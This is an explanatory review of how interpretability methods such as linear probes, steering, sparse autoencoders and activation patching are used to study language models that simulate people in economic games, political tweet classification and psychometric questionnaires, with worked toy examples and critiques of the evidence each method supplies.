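# How language models encode social concepts and choices in simulations of people, and what this shows about their reasoning

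## Simulated participants and the activations behind their answers

Social scientists use large language models, programs that continue a text one piece at a time, as stand-ins for people. The researcher writes a prompt that describes a person and a survey question or an economic game, then records the output as a participant's answer. Simulated participants are cheap and easy to recruit. What their answers reveal about people depends partly on how the model produces them, so some researchers have begun to examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes between the prompt and the answer. These activations carry information about political party, gender, generosity, emotion and the strategies of other players. It is still unclear how far such findings support the claim that a model reasons as people do.

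*Computational Basis of Large Language Models' Decision Making in Social Simulation* (Ma, 2026) measures and then alters the effect of a persona's gender on the answers of Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. In one trial, the prompt assigns the model a persona, or character to play, such as a 40-year-old woman. She and a stranger each have $20, and she has another $20 that she may share with the stranger, whom she will not meet afterwards. The model outputs the amount she gives. If it outputs $10, both players end with $30.

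### From prompt to answer

A tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each with its number in a fixed list, which for Llama 3.1 8B contains 128,256 tokens. The model looks up a vector, an ordered row of 4,096 numbers, for each token in the prompt. The vectors then pass through 32 layers in sequence. In each layer, an attention step adds information from earlier tokens, but not later ones, to each token's vector, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron processes the result. Both steps add their output to the existing vector rather than replacing it. The running total is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is an activation. The last token's vector can therefore take in information from "woman", "stranger" and "$20" earlier in the prompt at each of the 32 layers.

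An output layer turns the final activation at that last token into a probability for each of the 128,256 tokens. The program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one. The amount on the screen is therefore one draw from a distribution that a researcher can read directly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, take the ten most likely next tokens, discard those that do not name a possible gift, rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and use them to calculate the average gift. If "50" had a probability of 0.6, "0" had 0.2, "40" had 0.1 and the other seven tokens were not amounts, the average would be about $38.

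A prompt of 150 tokens produces 4,800 activations across the model's 32 layers, or nearly 20 million numbers. Anyone who has the model's weights, the learned numbers that define it, can copy any of these activations or overwrite them before the next layer uses them. Many studies record only the activations at the last token of the prompt, where the model computes the first token of its answer.

### The four games

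Four games recur in this work, largely because economists have already run them with thousands of people. The sums of money here come from the instructions given to simulated players in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (Jackson, Manning and colleagues, 2026).

In the dictator game, one player decides how much of $100 to give to another. A purely selfish player would give nothing, so economists commonly treat the gift as a measure of altruism. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split of $100, and if the responder rejects it, both get nothing. An offer of $40 may therefore reflect fairness or only fear of rejection.

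In the trust game, an investor with $100 decides how much to send to a banker. The amount sent is tripled, so $50 becomes $150, and the banker decides how much of that to return. In the public goods game, each of four players has $20 and decides how much to contribute to a common project, which pays every player half of the total contributions. A player who contributes a dollar gets back 50 cents, while the group as a whole receives $2. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends with $40, but a player who keeps the $20 while the other three contribute everything ends with $50.

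### Why researchers went inside the model

Agreement between simulated and human choices can be fragile. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, gave eight models a dictator game in ten wordings meant to be equivalent, and ran each wording ten times. They then varied the sum, the unit and the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's message) one at a time, with eight versions of each. The models tended to split the sum equally, whereas people give away about 28 percent on average. When the models departed from an equal split, they usually gave even more. DeepSeek and Claude stayed close to half under every version, while Gemini, Grok and to some extent Mixtral were erratic. A long system prompt written for DeepSeek's own assistant also led Gemini and GPT to give more.

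Some of this variation is hard to call an error, since ten kilograms of rice are not equivalent to ten dollars. But Gemini also gave away far more when the prompt stated the amount in "BTC" than in "Bitcoin", two names for the same currency. No account of altruism predicts that difference. Some of the variation may also come from misreadings, because each model converted its own free-text replies into amounts. The models tested, including Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may well be more consistent.

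Even a consistent answer would not show how the model reached it. A model that always gives half may have learned that equal splits are the usual reply to questions about sharing, or it may compute what each player ends up with and weigh the two sums. The main criticism of simulation in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) is that the same behaviour can come from entirely different internal mechanisms. The difference matters when a researcher moves to a setting that hasn't been tested. If only 25 cents of each dollar given reached the recipient, a model that weighs payoffs might change its answer, while a model that repeats the customary split would not. More behavioural tests of this kind can distinguish between some of the possible mechanisms. Measuring activations can also do this, and it can be applied to a single choice.

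### Directions, probes and steering in two dimensions

The basic measurements work the same way whether a model's activations hold 4,096 numbers or, as in this example, only two. A researcher runs many dictator prompts that call the player generous and many that call the player selfish, and records the activation at the last token of each. The activations average (5, 4) for the generous prompts and (2, 0) for the selfish ones. Subtracting the second average from the first gives (3, 4), the difference-in-means direction for generosity, which has length 5. If the researcher varies everything else in the prompts at random, as Ma does, the influence of the other variables roughly averages out.

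The same subtraction works for outputs. For example, the average activation before a gift of $10, minus the average before a gift of $0, might be (4, 3). The dot product compares this decision direction with the generosity direction, (3, 4), by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results: 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Dividing 24 by the two lengths, 5 and 5, gives the cosine similarity, 0.96. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between the directions, and is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. If the direction for the persona's age is (0.3, 0.4), its cosine similarity with the decision direction is also 0.96, but its dot product is only 2.4, because age moves the activation a tenth as far as generosity does. Ma reports both measures for this reason.

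A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a property from activations. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. With the weights (3, 4), the average generous activation scores 31 and the average selfish one 6, so the threshold might be 18.5, halfway between them. A new prompt with the activation (4, 3) scores 24, so the probe labels it generous.

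Steering changes the activation during a run. If a neutral prompt produces the activation (3, 2), adding half of the generosity direction makes it (4.5, 4), and subtracting half makes it (1.5, 0). The remaining layers continue from the altered numbers. The researcher then checks whether the gift rises when the direction is added and falls when it is subtracted.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that the direction that best detects a concept is generally not the best one for steering. In the toy model, this can happen when the second number varies a lot among prompts of the same kind for reasons unrelated to generosity, because a good probe then gives that number little weight. Suppose the variance within each group is 1 for the first number and 16 for the second, and the two vary independently. The standard correction (the Fisher discriminant)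 divides each entry of (3, 4) by its variance, which gives (3, 0.25), about 48 degrees from the original direction. Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness and sentiment in three open models, comparing directions at an equal side effect on unrelated text. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best directions for steering were at least as close to the plain difference in means as the best directions for probing.

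Probes require the researcher to name a concept in advance, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. An SAE is an auxiliary network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few components, called features, from a very large set. In the toy model it might write (5, 4) as 5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 2 × (1, 0), and (2, 0) as 2 × (1, 0) alone. A researcher who saw the feature (0.6, 0.8) active only in generous prompts might label it "generosity". Zhang and colleagues had more than eight million features to choose from across Llama's 32 layers. Such labels are interpretations, and Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, note that automatic descriptions of features can score well even when the structure they describe is random.

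In activation patching, a researcher replaces an activation in one run with an activation from another. For example, the researcher can run the selfish prompt, replace its activation (2, 0) with (5, 4) from the generous prompt at the same layer and token, and let the run finish. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) copied an activation from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into one about the Colosseum, and the model completed the second prompt with "Paris" instead of "Rome". With an SAE, a researcher can copy the strength of selected features and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

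### Four claims that need different evidence

A phrase such as "the model represents generosity" can rest on any of these measurements, and they do not all support the same claim.

The weakest claim is that a concept is decodable, meaning that a probe can recover it from the activations of prompts it was not trained on. This is often unsurprising, since the activations for a prompt containing the word "selfish" should differ from those for a prompt containing "generous". Joshi and colleagues give the example of a model's refusals, where an accurate probe shows that refusal is decodable at some layer but does not show whether that layer computes it.

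Another claim is that the geometry of a set of concepts resembles human data. The researcher compares angles or distances among activations with something measured in people, such as their ratings of how alike two emotions are. Because this comparison covers a whole arrangement of concepts, it is less likely to succeed by accident than a single probe. But angles depend on the scale of the axes, and Ma relays a warning that training can stretch some axes of such a space without changing the model's predictions. In the toy model, (−3, 4) and (4, 3) are at right angles. If the second entry of each vector is multiplied by ten and the next layer divides it by ten again, the output stays the same, but the cosine between the two directions rises from 0 to 0.98. The dot product changes too, so reporting both measures helps distinguish angle from length but does not remove this difficulty.

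A direction or component is causally effective if changing it changes the output. A direction can be decodable without being causally effective. Walsh and Barkett (2026) report an example in *Representation Without Control*, which studies Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. People tend to take more risk after a loss on paper than after one they have settled. Walsh and Barkett found a direction that separated settled from unsettled outcomes in new prompts, then added it at several strengths while the model chose a wager. The median change in the wager was zero at every strength. The mean wager rose slightly at both −50 (by about 12 Swiss francs) and +50 (by about 7), whereas a direction that controlled the wager would have raised it at one and lowered it at the other. They intervened at only one layer of one model, so the result does not rule out an effect elsewhere.

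Lastly, a component may be mediating, which means that the model's normal answer depends on it. Successful steering does not establish this, although Lincroft and colleagues describe interventions as showing what a model uses. Suppose the toy model had a third number that is zero in every normal run, but that later layers would turn into a larger gift if it were not zero. Steering along that number would increase the gift, even though no normal gift depends on it. To test for mediation, a researcher can change the persona from selfish to generous while holding the component at the value it had under the selfish persona, and measure how much of the usual increase in giving disappears. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of the field, classifies interpretability research by the kind of component that serves as the mediator. Even a clear result covers only the prompts tested,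 and Joshi and colleagues add that it does not show that the component is the only site of the behaviour.

### Which models researchers can open

These methods require access to a model's weights, or at least to a service that runs the model and exposes its activations. A company can use them on its own closed models, as Anthropic did when it trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet. Most other researchers rely on open-weight models, usually small ones. Ma used Llama 3.1 8B, as did Zhang and colleagues. Fan and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Llama, which is large for this literature.

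The best open-weight models are only a few months behind the closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that they had trailed by an average of four months since January. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the leading one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on December 3. The activation studies use much weaker models, such as Llama 3.1 8B from 2024, and these are often not the models that produce the simulated data. Jackson and colleagues generated their main results with GPT-4.1, whose activations outsiders cannot read. Ma expects the steering procedure to carry over to other transformers, which include nearly all current language models, because they all have a residual stream. But the size of an effect, the stability of its sign and the layer where it appears may differ between models, so researchers have to estimate every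 direction again for each model.

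## Decoding party affiliation and opponents' strategies with probes

Probes trained on a language model's activations can recover the party of a tweet's author, the ideology of a politician the model imitates, and the habits of an opponent in a game. For tweets and games, probes usually do better than the model does when asked directly. But a probe's score depends on the probe and the data as well as on the model, so a better score doesn't prove that the model holds more information than its answers show.

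### Training and testing a probe

Researchers start with labeled texts, such as tweets by Republicans and Democrats, and save the language model's activation for each one. A logistic regression, the most common kind of probe, gives each activation h a score, w · h + b, where w contains the weights and b is a constant. The formula 1/(1 + e^−score) turns the score into a probability, so a score of 0 becomes 50 percent and 2 becomes 88 percent. Training adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible, while the language model's weights stay fixed.

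A probe with 4,096 weights can fit nearly any labelling of 4,000 activations, including a random one, so a good fit to the training data is not evidence that the activations encode the label. Researchers usually penalise large weights, which discourages this kind of fit, and then score the probe on examples kept out of training. In five-fold cross-validation, they split the data into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing.

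Testing on new examples shows whether a probe has only memorised its training set, but a probe can still score well by relying on particular words or authors that appear in both the training and test sets.

### Control tasks and selectivity

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this. Hewitt and Liang studied ELMo, an early language model, with probes that labelled each word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other parts of speech. A probe could do well by memorising that "walk" is usually a verb, without reading any grammar from the activation. So they made a control task by drawing a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and using it wherever that word occurred. A probe can succeed at this task only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy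 on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network was so good at memorising that its score on the real task is weak evidence of what ELMo had computed.

The same control works for party affiliation. A researcher could flip a coin for each member of Congress and label all of that member's tweets with the result. Suppose a linear probe gets 88 percent on party and 58 percent on the coin flips, while a neural network gets 90 and 84. Their selectivities are 30 and 6. The network can evidently recognise authors, so it could have learned their parties one by one. To keep this from raising the test score, the researcher can hold out whole members, so that nobody's tweets appear in both the training and test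 sets. No probe can then predict the coin flips better than chance.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because giving each word one fixed tag removes the ambiguity of real language, which may make the task rather trivial. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the language model had random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends partly on how clearly the activations identify each word, not only on how much the probe can memorise. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov offered an alternative in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), which scores a probe by how few bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that becomes accurate only after seeing most of the labels scores worse, because the early labels are sent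 with little compression.

### The party of a tweet's author

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used a public dataset of 190,491 tweets that sitting members of Congress posted between September 2016 and February 2023. She ran the tweets through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trained a probe at every layer to predict the author's party. She evaluated the probes by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random Republican tweet gets a higher score than a random Democratic one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

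The cross-validated AUC was between 0.53 and 0.70 in the earliest layers, passed 0.92 at layer 14, and then rose slowly to 0.945. Some of the early rise probably has little to do with politics, because the probes use only the vector of each tweet's last token, which in the first layers contains little information about the words before it.

At layer 18, where Tam later intervened, the tweets' projections onto the finished probe direction had an AUC of 0.945. The cross-validated AUC, a more cautious estimate, was 0.935. The difference-in-means direction reached only 0.715. Tam concludes that the model represents partisanship in several dimensions. That may be right, but the probe is also a single direction, and the gap could also arise because tweets vary in topic, length and tone, which a trained probe can learn to discount. A similar gap appears in the toy model of generosity, where the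 two groups differ along one line and the second number varies a lot for unrelated reasons. If that variation follows a bell curve, the difference in means has an AUC of 0.86 and the corrected direction 0.99.

Tam also gave the model one tweet at a time and asked for the author's party. The model was right 64.4 percent of the time. This figure cannot be compared directly with the AUC, because accuracy depends on a cut-off and AUC depends only on how the tweets are ranked. Suppose a model gives three Republican tweets probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 of being Republican, and three Democratic tweets 0.6, 0.55 and 0.2. The AUC is 1 because every Republican tweet ranks above every Democratic one, but with a cut-off at 0.5 the model mislabels two of the Democratic tweets, so its accuracy is 67 percent.

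Tweets with no partisan signal, which Tam says are common, lower both accuracy and AUC, though not equally. Tam says they lower accuracy but do not penalise the probe. If 40 percent of each party's tweets had no partisan signal and the rest were perfectly clear, the best possible accuracy would be 80 percent and the best possible AUC 0.92, since the probe could only order two tweets without a signal by chance.

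If the probe's scores for each party followed bell curves of equal width, and the parties had equally many tweets, its AUC of 0.935 would correspond to an accuracy of roughly 86 percent, more than 20 points above that of the model's answers. But the probe was trained on about 150,000 labeled tweets, while the prompted model was given no labels. A classifier trained on the words of the same tweets, without a language model, would help show how much of the gap comes from those labels.

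Tam reports five-fold cross-validation but does not mention keeping each member's tweets in the same fold, which was possible because the dataset on Hugging Face lists a username beside each tweet. If she assigned tweets to folds at random, nearly every author in a test fold also appeared in training, since even a thousand members would average about 190 tweets each. Her example of a tweet without partisan content shows the risk. Rand Paul, a Republican senator, tweets "Happy Festivus" every December, so a probe trained on his greeting from one year could confidently label the next year's as Republican.

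Testing the probe only on members whose tweets were all held out of training would not remove every correlate of party. One of Marco Rubio's tweets in the dataset is a passage of scripture, and if Republicans quote the Bible more often, religious language predicts party even for authors the probe has not seen. Hu, Yang and colleagues warn in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that describing political opinion on a single axis can mix up distinct concepts in this way.

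Still, Tam's results with sparse autoencoders suggest that a good part of the signal is political. Five of the ten layer-18 features with the most weight in predicting party responded to recognisable partisan themes. The thirty tweets that most activated a feature for voting rights and democracy all came from Democrats. Another feature responded to attacks on the administration over the IRS, immigration and energy, and its top thirty tweets all came from Republicans. That feature may partly track which party is out of power. The top thirty tweets for a combative-language feature split almost evenly between the parties, 16 to 14.

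### Imitating politicians the probe has not seen

In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) prompted three 7-billion-parameter models (Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna) to write a statement as each of 552 American politicians, nearly all members of the 2019–2021 Congress. They trained probes to predict each politician's DW-NOMINATE score, which political scientists calculate from voting records and which runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). They probed attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention step, rather than the residual stream. Llama 2 has 1,024 heads. They trained each probe on half the politicians and tested it on the other half.

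The best head in each model gave a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the real scores. Neural-network probes did no better overall. With shuffled scores, the correlation fell to about 0.15, roughly what picking the best of a thousand useless probes would give. Choosing among many heads therefore does not explain the higher correlation.

It is less clear that the probes measure degrees of ideology. A probe that gave every member of a party the same score would still have a rank correlation of 0.87 with the ideology scale if the two parties were equally large and did not overlap on it. Correlations within each party would be a better test.

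Kim and colleagues also worry that the model might have memorised the politicians' scores, since the prompt contains little besides a name. They therefore applied the same probes, without retraining, to prompts that asked for a statement from one of 400 news outlets. The predictions had rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.80 with human ratings of the outlets' slant. Memorised voting scores cannot explain this, since news outlets do not have them. The model may still have learned each outlet's slant separately, but even then it encodes the slant of Fox News and of a Republican senator in similar directions, which requires more than a list of names and scores.

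### Steering and removing the party direction

To test whether these directions affect the output, Kim and colleagues added the probes' weights to the activations of 16 to 96 heads while the models wrote 1,134 short essays on nine issues. GPT-4o rated the essays' slant, and its ratings of a sample had agreed closely with those of ten human readers. When at least 64 heads were steered, the correlation between the strength of steering and the slant was 0.61 for Llama 2, 0.40 for Mistral and 0.38 for Vicuna. Steering worked best on immigration and abortion and less well on free speech and trust in science. Steering from the middle layers onward had almost no effect, even though ideology can be decoded there. Vicuna's most predictive head, for example, is in layer 24 of 32.

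Tam steered the model at layer 18 with 150 prompts, changing the activation by 15 to 30 percent of its length. When steered left, the model completed "Medicare for All would" with praise for comprehensive coverage. When steered right, it called the policy a nightmare for taxpayers and attributed that remark and an apparently invented statistic to a real Republican congressman. Steering also changed some answers that were not about politics. When asked where to move, the model suggested Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle under one steering direction and Oklahoma City, Omaha and Tulsa under the other. Its advice on cars and home energy showed no partisan change.

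The direction does not consistently match policy positions. Both completions about repealing Obamacare opposed repeal. On adding seats to the Supreme Court, the leftward completion had Barack Obama calling the idea a grave threat, and the rightward one argued that it would be constitutional. The direction may affect whom the text quotes and how it sounds more than what it recommends. Tam presents sample completions rather than ratings of all 150, so it is hard to tell how often each pattern occurs. Comparing the results with those from random directions of the same size would also help in interpreting them.

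Removing the direction (ablation) comes closer to testing mediation, that is, whether the model's usual slant depends on this direction. If it does, the text should be neutral after ablation. The completion of "Bernie Sanders represents" was a plain description of his office. But "Medicare for All would" was completed with "a step back for patient care and physician autonomy", and the completion on Obamacare still leaned left. Tam suggests that the slant may be spread across the model's weights, that partisanship may occupy more than one dimension, or that later layers may rebuild what she removed. The examples do not distinguish between these explanations, but they indicate that the direction is at most one of several ways party affects the text.

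The choice of steering direction may also explain the uneven results. Tam steered with probe weights, as did Kim and colleagues, but Sadeghi and Becker found that the best directions for steering usually lie closer to the difference in means. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, used the difference in means for a similar reason and report shifting models' answers to a political questionnaire in five languages.

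### When the same direction changes its meaning

A probe can pass all of these tests and still fail in a different context. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They read the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". For each question, they subtracted the wrong answer's score from the right answer's, then summed the differences to get a margin. For example, if the right answer scores 3 and the wrong one −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes these scores to −1 and 2, the question adds −3, and the probe now classifies the false answer as factual.

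Lampinen and colleagues first told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers. The margin for basic science questions turned negative. This suggested that the probe was tracking something like the answer the context called for, which is normally the true answer. So they added opposite-day prompts to the training data and obtained a direction that tracked the facts both with and without those prompts.

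Even this direction flipped on some questions during longer conversations. After a dialogue in which a chatbot discussed its own consciousness, the probe still sorted general questions correctly, but it reversed on questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences). A conversation about the spiritual power of chakras had the same effect on questions about chakras. The model's own accuracy in answering the chakra questions also fell from 78 percent to zero, while its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99 to 95 percent.

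Replaying a script written by another model was enough to shift the margin. When the script had two chatbots argue about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth with the speaker. Science fiction stories had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role play, in which the direction follows what the current character would assert rather than any lasting change in what the model has learned.

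This matters for simulated participants because a persona prompt also assigns a role. A probe trained on neutral text may no longer measure the same thing once the prompt tells the model to play a retired farmer from Texas, so researchers would need to recheck it under the personas they use. Steering has the same problem. Lampinen and colleagues found that one intervention could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. The shifts were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and slight in the 4-billion one, so the small models common in this literature may be less affected. The experiments cover only a few conversations, most chosen to be extreme.

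### Estimating an opponent's strategy

The party of a tweet's author is fixed, but a player in a game has to estimate something hidden from a growing record of moves. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) used three games to look for such estimates in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B.

In the repeated matrix games, the model and an opponent each choose A or B in every round, and a payoff table determines their points. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability that the model has to infer. The prompt includes a history of up to 30 rounds, in which a random policy, rather than the model itself, chose the model's moves. The second game is a version of poker with three players, 20 cards and three betting rounds, and each player sees only one card. In the third, The Chameleon, three of the four players know a secret word and the fourth, the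 chameleon, does not. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who the chameleon is.

Sobotka and colleagues trained linear probes to recover the hidden facts from the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the model acts. They call the result an internal belief, using "belief" as game theorists do, for an estimate of something hidden, without applying philosophers' stricter criteria. They also used a verbal probe, which means asking the model directly in the same context. The internal probes were more accurate than the verbal probe for four of five hidden facts: the opponent's strategy, the equilibrium of a matrix game, an opponent's card and the identity of the chameleon. The exception was the secret word, for which they used the model's own word vectors instead of a trained probe. They use the term "observation-belief gap" for the difference between the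 hidden facts and the beliefs that can be recovered.

As with Tam's tweets, the trained probe has an advantage in this comparison, because it learned from 2,600 games and the verbal probe had no training. If an opponent has played A in both of two rounds, the observed frequency of A is 100 percent. But if all strategies were equally likely at the start, as they were here, the best estimate of the opponent's probability of playing A is 75 percent. A trained probe can learn to make this correction. The models sometimes replied with fractions such as 4/6, which suggests that at least some of their answers were observed frequencies. Part of the gap between the two probes may therefore come from what the trained probe learned about how the experimenters generate opponents.

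A linear probe might also do the inference itself, by combining moves that the activations only record. To check this in Llama, Sobotka and colleagues trained a linear predictor directly on the payoffs, past moves and round number. It predicted the opponent's strategy nearly as well as the probe on Llama's activations did, because the strategy is close to a simple count of moves. But it did no better than chance at predicting the equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither player gains by switching alone) or which of two described types the opponent belonged to, and the probe did much better on both. The equilibrium and the opponent's type are nonlinear functions of the prompt, so the network must do more than copy its inputs.

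That is good evidence against simple copying, but it does not settle whether the model computes the equilibrium itself. Even a network with random weights mixes its inputs nonlinearly, and a linear probe can sometimes compute a new quantity from the mixture. Probing a randomly initialised model would test whether that happened here. The minimum-description-length method gives some reassurance, because encoding the labels for the opponent's type took about 1.85 times fewer bits with Llama's activations than without them, and 1.2 times fewer with gpt-oss's.

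Probes identify an opponent's type less accurately when the inference has more steps. When the prompt listed one strategy for each type, probes on the larger models identified the type more than 75 percent of the time. When each type had different strategies for "red" and "blue" rounds, they did so less than 65 percent of the time. A nonlinear probe's accuracy fell in the same way, so using linear probes does not fully explain the drop.

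### Drift from Bayesian updating

Bayes' rule specifies how far each new move should shift an estimate of the opponent's type. In one prompt, type 1 plays A with probability 0.28 and type 2 with probability 0.63. Each time the opponent plays A, the rule multiplies the odds on type 1 by 0.28/0.63, or about 0.44. If the two types start out equally likely, one play of A lowers the probability of type 1 to 31 percent.

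Sobotka and colleagues compared changes in the decoded log odds with the changes Bayes' rule requires. In Llama's early rounds the two were closely correlated and about equal in size, but later the decoded changes became too small. Across the three models, the correlation for internal beliefs fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 of the matrix games, and by the third turn in poker and The Chameleon.

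Some of this drift could be measurement error. Each change is the difference between two probe readings, and the direction the probe reads may shift as the history grows, as it did in the conversations that Lampinen and colleagues studied. But a faulty probe cannot explain why the models' verbal estimates drifted too. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reason in writing before they answer, also drifted, though more slowly.

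### From a correct belief to a poor action

A player can estimate an opponent well and still choose badly. Take a matrix game with these payoffs for the model:

| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Model plays A | 8 | 2 |
| Model plays B | 3 | 6 |

Suppose the opponent plays A 30 percent of the time and the probe recovers that figure. Playing A is worth 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.8 points on average, and playing B is worth 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 6 = 5.1, so the model should play B. If it plays A anyway, the probe result suggests that the error lies in how the model gets from its estimate to its move. An observer who saw only the move might instead blame a wrong estimate, because A would be the better choice against an opponent who played A more than 44 percent of the time.

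Sobotka and colleagues often found this pattern, which they call the belief-action gap. In about 95 percent of the matrix games, the best response to the decoded belief would have earned more on average than the model's own mixture of moves. That count includes small losses, such as when a model plays the better move 99 percent of the time, so the average loss is more informative. In the example, a model that plays A one time in three earns 4.67 points, compared with 4.45 for random play and 5.1 for the best response, which puts it a third of the way from random play to the best response. Llama got 34.4 percent of the way on average.

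The experiment shows that the models made poor use of information available to them, whether or not the probe found how they represent it. The result concerns the opponent's strategy, the only quantity that a linear predictor could recover from the raw history almost as well as the probe could. Acting on the model's own verbal estimates would also have raised its payoffs.

One cause is a preference for the letter A. Llama often gave A a probability above 0.9 when it was the best response, but the probability it gave B when B was best was much lower and varied widely. The preference for A persisted when Sobotka and colleagues listed B first. Stating the decoded belief in the prompt reduced this bias and changed the models' choices considerably, but did not consistently raise their payoffs.

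Sobotka and colleagues steered the model by adding the probe's weights to its activations to simulate a different opponent, then compared its choices with those it made when it actually faced that opponent. In the matrix games, steering moved the choices closer to the target in around 70 percent of trials, where chance is 50 percent. It did no better than chance for gpt-oss in poker or for the secret word in The Chameleon. The decoded direction therefore has some influence on moves in the matrix games. The chance-level results are harder to interpret, because the model may use a richer representation of the opponent that the probe only partly captures.

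The belief-action gap is smaller in newer models but still present. For GPT-5.4 mini, acting on its verbal estimates would have improved the payoff in 8.5 percent of two-action games and 28.1 percent of three-action games.

A model also does not seem to need a decodable belief about its opponent's type to play well. In the hardest version of the opponent-type task, the prompt gave only two possible payoff tables, and the model had to derive each type's strategy from them. The probes were least accurate in this version, in some cases near chance. Yet Llama chose the best response to the true type 94 percent of the time, more often than in the easier versions. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that Llama may have acted directly on the payoffs and the history, without first working out which type it faced.

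## Comparing the arrangement of internal directions with human data

Each probe recovers one property from a model's activations, so accurate probes for loneliness and life satisfaction do not show whether the model's representations of the two are related as they are in human data. To test this, researchers extract a direction for each of many concepts, calculate the cosine similarity of every pair, and compare these similarities with the correlations between the same concepts in human data. The two sets of values match closely in some models. But a model can give human-like answers even when they barely match, so it is unclear what the match contributes to the answers.

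### Comparing two tables

Suppose a model's activations consist of only two numbers, and its directions are (5, 0) for loneliness, (4, 3) for negative affect (unpleasant emotions such as fear and distress) and (−3, 4) for life satisfaction. Each direction has length 5, so the cosine of two directions is their dot product divided by 25. The last column gives invented correlations between these concepts among people who answered questionnaires on all three.

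| Pair | Cosine in the model | Correlation among people |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness and negative affect | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Loneliness and life satisfaction | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Negative affect and life satisfaction | 0.0 | −0.3 |

The correlation between the two columns, called the Mantel correlation, is 0.97. It measures how well the patterns match and does not depend on the overall size of the numbers, so halving every cosine would leave it unchanged.

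The rows are not independent, because an error in the loneliness direction changes two of the three. With 16 concepts, it would change 15 of 120. An ordinary significance test would ignore this dependence, but the Mantel test accounts for it by shuffling the names of the concepts rather than the individual entries. If the loneliness and life satisfaction directions swap names, the cosine column becomes 0, −0.6 and 0.8, and the correlation falls to 0.13. Three names have six possible orders, and the original order gives the highest correlation, so the p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17. With only three concepts, it can never be lower. Sixteen concepts have about 21 trillion orders, so researchers typically sample 10,000 of them.

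A low p-value means the match is unlikely to be a coincidence of labelling, but the match could still be crude. A model that only separated pleasant traits from unpleasant ones might match the human data fairly well, because the human data contain the same division.

### Sixteen subscales in 14 models

*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (Hsu, Chou and Chen, 2026) uses the answers of 272 Taiwanese university students to seven questionnaires in Traditional Chinese. The questionnaires cover empathy, emotion, peace of mind, personality, self-image, life satisfaction and loneliness. Their 114 questions form 16 subscales, each a group of questions that measures one trait.

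To find a model's direction for a subscale, Hsu and colleagues gave it a prompt with answers to all 114 questions. They set the answers on that subscale to the maximum and chose the rest at random. The model then answered 20 open-ended questions, such as how it spends a weekend, and they averaged its activations over the text it wrote. They repeated this with the subscale's answers at the minimum and subtracted one average from the other. They used ten random sets of answers for the other questions, so each average covered 200 pieces of text.

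They tested seven Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, each in a base version, trained only to predict text, and an instruct version, trained further to follow instructions. The Mantel correlation with the students' data was 0.66 for Qwen 14B Instruct, 0.42 for Qwen 7B Instruct and 0.37 for Llama 8B Instruct. It was close to zero in the smaller models and no higher than 0.14 in any base model.

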